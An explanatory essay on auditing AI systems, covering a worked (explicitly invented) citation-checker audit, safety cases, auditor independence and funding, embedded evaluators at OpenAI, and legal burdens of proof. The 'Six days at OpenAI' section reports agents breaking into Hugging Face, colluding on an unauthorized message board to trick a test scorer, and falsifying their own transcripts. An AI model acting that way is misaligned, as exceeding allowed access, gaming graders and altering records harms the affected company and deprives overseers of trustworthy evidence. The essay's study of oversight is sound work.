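The results that follow are invented. The auditor takes one citation from each of 10,000 briefs and submits them through ordinary customer accounts. The system labels them in the same proportions as in its original record. She draws 200 verdicts at random from each combination of court and label, then looks up all 800 citations in court records. At ten minutes each, this takes about 133 hours.

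The auditor needs a rule for citations she can't find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked legal citations against CourtListener, a database of American court opinions, and recorded those with no match as unverifiable instead of fabricated. Its database checks left 14,476 of 40,840 citations (35.4%), in law and other fields, unverifiable. Gaps in a reference source can make real citations look fabricated, but not the reverse. An auditor who counted every missing ruling as a fabrication would therefore count some of the citation system's false alarms as correct.

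The auditor asks court clerks about the rulings she can't find, and ten remain unresolved. All ten are state citations that the system labeled "fabricated". She counts them as errors in the table.

| Court and label | Verdicts in the batch | Looked up | Confirmed correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, "genuine" | 8,658 | 200 | 200 | 98.1% to 100% |
| Federal, "fabricated" | 342 | 200 | 98 | 42% to 56% |
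| State, "genuine" | 662 | 200 | 199 | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| State, "fabricated" | 338 | 200 | 12 | 3% to 10% |

To estimate the overall accuracy, she weights each result by the number of verdicts in its group:

(8,658 × 1 + 342 × 0.49 + 662 × 0.995 + 338 × 0.06) / 10,000 ≈ 0.95

The interval is about 93.3% to 95.5%, so the accuracy claim narrowly passes. Accuracy is 98% for federal citations and 68% for state ones. If all ten unresolved citations were fabrications, the share of correct "fabricated" labels on state citations would rise from 6% to 11%, and overall accuracy would hardly change. The system catches 190 of the 200 planted federal fakes and 191 of the 200 state ones, which is enough to pass.

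The search claim fails. The operator's log contains 9,000 queries, one for each federal citation and none for the state ones.

Published results for real checkers use F1, which combines the share of a checker's flags that are right with the share of bad citations it catches. The best model in *Who Checks the Citations?* scored 68.8%. On its original record, the invented system's F1 score for fabrications would be 43% (2 × 190 / (2 × 190 + 490 + 10)), despite its 95% accuracy. The 68.8% and 43% scores aren't comparable, because the benchmark includes subtler errors and a different share of bad citations.

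### Switching off the database

With the vendor's cooperation, the auditor runs the same 800 citations again with the database off. She already knows the answers, so this requires no new lookups. She also repeats the run with the database on, to see how many labels change anyway, and finds that only five do. Weighted as before, the results are:

| Citations | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|
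| Federal | 98% | 71% |
| State | 68% | 68% |
| All | 95% | 71% |

Accuracy on federal citations falls by 27 points, far more than chance could explain. The search therefore accounts for much of the system's accuracy on those citations. Accuracy on state citations doesn't change, as she would expect from the log.

If federal accuracy had stayed at 98%, the search would not have been the reason the system was accurate on those citations. The 98% would still be a correct measurement, but the vendor would have to delete "because" from its claim. The search might still be a useful backup. If memory and the database could each supply nearly all the answers, removing either one alone would make little difference. To find out what the search added, the auditor would have to test the system on rulings issued after its training, which the model couldn't remember.

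Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that writes answers with citations and uses a separate module to verify that the cited passages support them. Removing the module barely affected whether the answers were correct, but made the citations much worse. Someone who had measured only the answers' correctness would have concluded that the verification did nothing. An auditor should therefore decide before the test which result the check is supposed to improve.

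She should also remove only the part she is asking about. *CiteCheck* (2026) tested a checker for scientific citations and found that removing a second, reviewing pass lowered its accuracy from 88.9% to 84.9%, which is good evidence that the pass helps. The full checker also beat systems that relied on web search, but the paper warns against crediting the checker's databases alone, because no experiment compared database search with web search while keeping everything else the same.

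### What the auditor may sign

On these invented results, the auditor could sign the following:

> The auditor tested version 3 of the citation system, identified by the attached hash, on 10,000 citations from briefs filed in October 2026, of which 9,000 were to federal appellate rulings and 1,000 to state trial-court rulings. She tested only whether each cited ruling exists. The system does not check every citation against a database. It searched for all the federal citations and none of the state ones. Its verdicts were right about 95% of the time (95% interval: 93.3% to 95.5%), or 98% for federal citations and 68% for state ones. With the database off, federal accuracy fell to 71%. "Genuine" labels were right at least 98% of the time for federal citations and 97% for state ones, allowing for sampling error. "Fabricated" labels were right 42% to 56% of the time for federal citations and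 3% to 10% for state ones, or somewhat more if the ten unresolved citations were fabrications, so a "fabricated" label is only a reason to look the citation up. This finding expires on May 31, 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the weights, instructions, sampling settings or search software, or lets the database fall more than 30 days behind. It does not cover other courts or fakes designed to deceive this system. The overall figure of 95% applies only where about a tenth of the citations are to state trial courts.

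Each verdict needs its own check of the range claim. Suppose a lawyer receives the label "genuine" on a federal appellate citation in January 2027, with a signed hash that matches the audited version and an up-to-date database. The finding covers her verdict, and she can use the figure of at least 98%. A "fabricated" label on a state citation is also within the tested range, but its figure is far below the pass mark. The audit supplies no figure for a citation to a bankruptcy court because nobody has tested the system on bankruptcy cases, though it may be excellent on them.

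No formula gives the expiry date, so the auditor has to judge how quickly conditions will change. Six months might be too long if a new chatbot began inventing much more convincing citations in January. The auditor could guard against this by testing the system on a few dozen new fake citations each month and withdrawing the finding if the system missed too many.

### Safety cases

The finding contains several claims, and a reader needs to know what supports each one. Engineers in dangerous industries set this out in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The reader assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

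A safety case must be about outcomes, which Buhl and colleagues contrast with claims about a product's design or the procedure its makers followed. "I check every citation" is a claim about procedure, so a safety case could use it only to support a conclusion such as "lawyers who use this system will rarely cite fabricated cases in their filings".

Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize a published AI safety case in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. They recommend Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that divides a main goal into smaller goals until each rests on specific data or results. Part of the citation audit would look like this:

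| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system searches for federal citations | The operator logs every query, and the vendor can't edit the log | 9,000 queries matched to 9,000 citations |
| "Genuine" labels on federal citations are right at least 98% of the time | The auditor chose the verdicts at random and used records independent of the vendor's database | 200 of 200 correct |
| A customer's verdict came from the audited version | Different weights or software would have a different hash | The signed hash sent with the verdict |

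A critic can use the middle column to decide what to check. For example, if the court records and the vendor's database shared a supplier, the same 200 correct verdicts would be much weaker evidence.

Safety engineers look for defeaters too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each one, especially if the assessors dismiss it. The citation auditor might use ordinary customer accounts and therefore dismiss the worry that the vendor recognized her test. If she recorded that reason, a reviewer could object that no ordinary customer submits 10,000 citations in a week.

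According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a defeater in a qualitative assessment either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, while quantitative methods assign a level of confidence. Quantitative methods suit the monthly fakes, because one extra miss should lower confidence slightly without refuting anything. They suit a shared supplier less well, because nobody could say how much to lower confidence.

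*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. The vendor's sentence asserts safety directly, while the signed finding includes many constraints, which make it less useful for advertising but much easier to defend.

Safety cases can also mislead. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance. They report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They criticize AI safety cases for relying mostly on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested.

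That criticism applies to the citation audit too. The auditor found that the system skips the search for state citations, but did not find out why, or whether the vendor has any procedure for catching such faults. A full safety case would start from the harm, such as a lawyer filing a fabricated case, and show how decisions in design, testing and monitoring make it less likely. The developer would also update it for as long as the system was in use. Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a set amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer must prepare a new case.

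Developers don't yet claim to meet this standard for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

### When there is no answer key

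The citation auditor can look up the right answers. But suppose the lawyer asks a language model which of two real precedents she should lead with in a contract appeal. No court record contains the answer. Shai Vardi and João Sedoc address such cases in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a paper from September 2026. They ask how widely a recommendation is supported, and divide recommendations into four categories:

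- No Warrant: the recommendation lacks support even in the situation described.
- Conditional Warrant: it has support there, but not in every reasonable narrower version of the situation.
- Basic Warrant: it has support in all of those, but not in every reasonable broader or related situation.
- Strong Warrant: it has support in all of them.

They leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined, and nobody can observe warrant directly. They therefore estimate it with a "reliance certificate", which records whether a model's choice between two options changes under four tiers of tests:

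| Tier | What the tester does | Category if the choice first reverses here |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Asks the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | Reorders or rewords the question without changing the decision | No Warrant |
| T2 | Narrows the situation, for example to appeals before one judge | Conditional |
| T3 | Broadens or shifts it, for example to appeals of every kind | Basic |

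A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. A single reversal fails a tier, and passing a later tier can't make up for it. If the model switched precedents when the lawyer listed the two in reverse order, she would have no basis for relying on its advice. If its choice reversed only for one judge, she would need to find out who was hearing the appeal.

In one of Vardi and Sedoc's tests of the certificate, most human raters agreed with the intended tier for 23 of 24 sampled question changes. In another, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions, ten for each category. For all six models, the certificate's average category never fell as the experts' category rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. Exact matches were less common, ranging from 30% of questions for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A certificate that assigned No Warrant to every question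 would have matched 25%.

The certificate also captured how stable the models' answers were, which their stated confidence did not. The researchers asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models reported 100% confidence but changed their answers when asked again or asked differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but never changed its answer.

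They had no correct answers to compare against, so they used agreement among people instead. On 100 questions, higher categories went with greater agreement for all seven models tested, significantly so for six, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. This is fair evidence that the certificate measures something real, but agreement is a poor substitute for truth. People split about 64% to 36% on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, although the scientific evidence is much less evenly divided.

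The certificate can also overstate a recommendation's support, because it is based on a limited number of variations. At T0, a model that reversed its choice 10% of the time would still pass all ten repetitions about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The other tiers use about four rewordings, eight narrower situations and eight broader or related ones, which might not include the variation that matters to the lawyer.

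A more serious problem is the model that Vardi and Sedoc call "stubborn", which sticks to every recommendation, good or bad, and so earns Strong Warrant each time. A citation checker with a gap in its database similarly repeats the same mistake on every run. Where an answer key exists, the certificate therefore can't replace checking answers against it. Where none exists, Vardi and Sedoc suggest trying a model on a varied set of decisions before adopting it, and being wary if it gives nearly all of them the same category. They also advise against using the certificate alone to decide whether to act, because that also depends on the stakes.

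## Who should audit, and with what access?

A lawyer who reads the auditor's signed finding hasn't seen the court records or the operator's log, so she relies on the auditor's word that "genuine" labels on federal citations are right at least 98% of the time. She has good reason to do so only if the auditor knows how to run such a test, gains nothing from a particular result, and can publish unfavorable results as freely as favorable ones.

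### What a clean report is worth

Suppose half of all citation checkers have a serious fault, and auditors never report a fault that isn't there. How much a clean report should reassure the lawyer then depends on who wrote it:

| The auditor | Faulty products that get a clean report | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of faults and publishes them all | 20% | 17% |
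| Finds 20% of faults and publishes them all | 80% | 44% |
| Finds 80%, but lets vendors talk her out of half of those | 60% | 38% |
| Finds 80%, but lets vendors talk her out of all of them | 100% | 50% |

The lawyer would see the same clean report in every case. To find out which kind of auditor wrote it, she needs evidence about the auditor. If that evidence comes from a second auditor, she needs evidence about the second one too, and so on. The same regress arises if most users have to depend on certifying bodies, as Schmidt and Blatt suggest they will.

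Spot checks can shorten the regress, though nothing can end it. After the audit, the auditor could publish the 200 federal citations she judged genuine, and the lawyer could look up 20 of them at random. If only 85% of her verdicts were correct, the lawyer would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.85²⁰) in about three hours of work. Publication would also reveal those citations to the vendor, so the next audit would need new ones.

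Somebody could also test auditors on systems with planted faults, as researchers have done with models trained to hide a behaviour. A second auditor helps if she uses different methods and has a different source of income, because she is then less likely to repeat the first auditor's mistakes. A public body could inspect auditors and withdraw their licences. People would then have to trust that body, but one body is easier to watch than dozens of auditors.

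### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such a system. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, independent outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and assess its products and conduct against the standards that apply. The auditors need extensive but well-protected access to information the company doesn't publish. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

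The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer may use riskier models internally, or change a product's instructions or tools after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and protecting a product well does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server. The citation audit's finding could likewise be accurate but useless to courts if the vendor sold them a different version from the one audited.

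The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor verifies for herself. Its four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, work roughly as follows:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape her | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
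| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to look anywhere | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
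| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and sites she can inspect without warning | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows about | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

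A published finding should state its level because the same sentence can rest on very different evidence. "We found no undisclosed training runs" means little at AAL-1, where the auditor relies largely on the company's own account. At AAL-3, the auditor would have compared records of the company's computing power with its known projects.

Deep access creates risks for the developer, whose weights and methods are valuable and sometimes dangerous. The proposal suggests on-site work, monitored computers, nondisclosure agreements, and secure environments where the auditor can run tests without copying the model or letting the company watch. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Otherwise, a company could improve its audit result by hiding unfavorable evidence.

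Findings should also expire when the facts they rely on change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. They would monitor fast-changing matters, such as a product's settings, automatically and continuously. The citation finding's expiry date and monthly test with new fakes apply this approach on a small scale.

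Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. All three organizations evaluate AI models and might do the auditing, which is a reason to check the proposal's arguments about demand for audits with some care. But these staff also have the most experience of what companies withhold.

### Credit ratings and auditor shopping

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in auditors will favour speed and low cost over safety. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst balked at giving the top rating. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten their survival, while a strict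 agency would have lost business at once.

A vendor who chooses which audit report to publish can get a clean one for a faulty system even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the vendor of a faulty citation checker separately hires three auditors who each have an 80% chance of finding the fault, and whose misses are independent. The vendor has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8³). If every vendor did this and published only the best report, a checker with a clean report would have a 33% chance of being faulty, compared with 17% if each vendor hired a single auditor. These figures assume that half of all checkers are faulty and that auditors never fail a sound one.

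Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, because much of the harm would fall on other people, whereas someone buying a building wants it not to burn down. Lawyers have a reason to want strict audits of citation checkers, since a court can punish them for filing an invented case. An employer using AI to screen job applicants has less to lose from its mistakes than the applicants do.

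Scholl is directly criticizing a different plan, in which developers certified by a licensed private body gain some protection from liability. That protection makes a lenient certificate especially valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against the same danger: standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for an auditor, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

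Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, enough for at least ten AAL-2 audits at the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors, so that none came to depend on one company.

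Scholl anticipates part of this, objecting that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. I think this objection is weaker than his first, because the fund could give more work to auditors who find more planted faults. Auditors would then compete to detect problems instead of to please clients. Developers would still have to be kept from controlling the fund.

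An auditor who takes no money from an AI company still has a reason to be polite to it if the company can refuse to readmit her. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

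California's AB 1405 addresses a narrower problem, the conduct of auditors. In its 2025 form, the bill would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Such a register makes it easier to discover that an auditor has a bad history, but it doesn't by itself require any developer to hire an auditor or give one access.

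### A small field

There are also few people to do the work. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage describes them as insiders who want more accountability. He may be right, but an auditor would have to disclose such gifts.

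Short deadlines make the shortage worse. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and said so publicly, so readers can discount the result. They could not have done this if the system card had said only that an outside group had tested the model.

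Insurers and large customers could help fund more auditors by requiring audits before they sign contracts, as Brundage hopes. But even with more money, it takes time to train people who understand both model training and fraud, and rushing to certify new auditors would recreate the problem of incompetent ones. For the next few years, it seems better to do a few deep audits of the most capable systems than a shallow audit of every product.

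### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the terms on which they worked.

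The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned remedies. It could also redact anything non-public. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

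The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

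The transcripts were the investigators' main evidence, and some of the agents under investigation had altered them. An auditor who assumed that a log is accurate because a machine produced it would have missed this, which is a practical reason to want records that the audited system cannot write to.

The investigators acknowledge that their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because the transcripts were so long. Wijk later described this AI analysis as "very credulous" because the reasoning in the transcripts often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The analysis also had the problem of a checker sharing the weaknesses of what it checks, since it used models similar to those involved in the attack.

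Having more time made a large difference to the team's conclusions. OpenAI had first invited them for two days. Cotra said that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't learn how the agents had organized themselves until the last day. If they had published after the first visit, they would have been wrong about important things, even though they would have been just as honest and independent.

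Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls when drafting and redacting theirs, though they stand by its substantive conclusions. I take this as a reason to trust the report's claims, but to be more careful about what they left out.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is a better indication of how serious the incident was. OpenAI replied that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it would use the experience to support later investigations better. Its own technical report covers the whole two months in less depth. METR's team didn't see that report before publication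 and didn't check its claims.

The investigators also did more than an outsider could have with public information, and their published findings were unflattering. The same was true of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four companies supplied internal models. That report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and analyze their training data.

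### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month at the White House, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would have access like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies as part of a business relationship, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. This doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient. But Arthur Andersen, which earned consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, is the standard example of why auditors should not have other business with the client. Readers also can't take a conflict into account if the firms don't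 disclose it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". On September 22, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published their findings. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, if the delay is limited and the report still describes the original problem.

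On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their project, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their terms differ:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.
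- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI calls the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.
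- Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo's contract gives the most detail on what happens to unfavourable findings. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

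These protections are useful because readers will at least learn that a gap exists, but they still leave OpenAI with much control over the evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

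The pilots have some features of the January proposal's AAL-2, such as access to training data and months on site for Apollo, but lack others, such as a broad choice of staff to interview. Assessors get much less access than employees have, so the pilots also fall well short of what Altman promised. Critics are right about that, but they would be wrong to dismiss the results in advance, because an assessor with narrow access can still refute a claim by finding one clear counterexample. If she finds no problems, her result should count for less than it would with fuller access.

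### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so a dispute that became public in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, matters directly to their work. Two of the researchers, who were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

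The researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

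OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says that a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter describes. It also says that it agrees with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models and remains committed to embedding outside assessors. An earlier statement, which thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, said that the researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

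Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't said what the three disclosed, and they can't easily prove they disclosed nothing improper. The announcement of the four assessors a month later counts against the fear that OpenAI would use the firings to break with METR, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired the three.

Either account is a problem for an auditor. If the researchers are right, employees will learn that they can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share, and more cautious colleagues may now say nothing. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help in both cases. So would a way for staff to report to the auditor in confidence, which a list of approved contacts doesn't provide.

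### Who has to prove that the computer was right?

When audits are voluntary, the developer decides whether to produce evidence of reliability. But when one side in a court case relies on a computer's output, one of the parties must bear the burden of proof on whether the computer was reliable.

English law once required anyone who used a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission criticized it as impractical. Courts returned to the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. For devices such as speedometers and cash tills, this avoids a lot of pointless testimony.

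The Post Office's Horizon system, which kept the accounts of local post offices, showed the weakness of the presumption. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on shortfalls in Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

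The presumption was one of several causes. The Post Office failed to disclose known problems with Horizon, and some defendants pleaded guilty under pressure. The presumption made those failures more damaging because a defendant had to produce evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove there was none, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption.

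American rule-makers have proposed putting the burden of proof for some machine-generated evidence on the party offering it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert, and a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output is more likely than not based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended on February 16, 2026. Even if it passes every remaining stage, it can't take effect before December 2027.

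These conditions closely resemble the questions an auditor asks about a process claim, because a reliable method is of little use if nobody applied it to the case. One objection to the rule is that it might encourage parties to offer an AI system's output without an expert whom the other side can question. A judge would then have to assess reliability from documents alone and would need something like the auditor's finding, with its error rates and limits.

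Suppose a bar association accuses a lawyer of inventing a state trial-court case, and its only evidence is the citation system's "fabricated" label. Under a presumption like the English one, she would have to suggest a malfunction. But the label could be wrong without one. On the system's original record, 319 of its 338 "fabricated" labels on such citations were wrong when it was working as usual. The association would fail under a standard like Rule 707's, which would require it to show that labels of this kind are reliable.

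The burden of proof should normally fall on the party relying on the output, especially if that party also controls the logs. The old English rule shows that this burden can be too heavy. A court could therefore accept a recent independent audit instead of requiring fresh proof for every routine record, and ask for more when the other side identifies a specific reason for doubt. The accused lawyer could also end her case by producing the ruling. Many of the people the Post Office prosecuted had no equivalent document, because the main record of the missing money was the accounts they were disputing.
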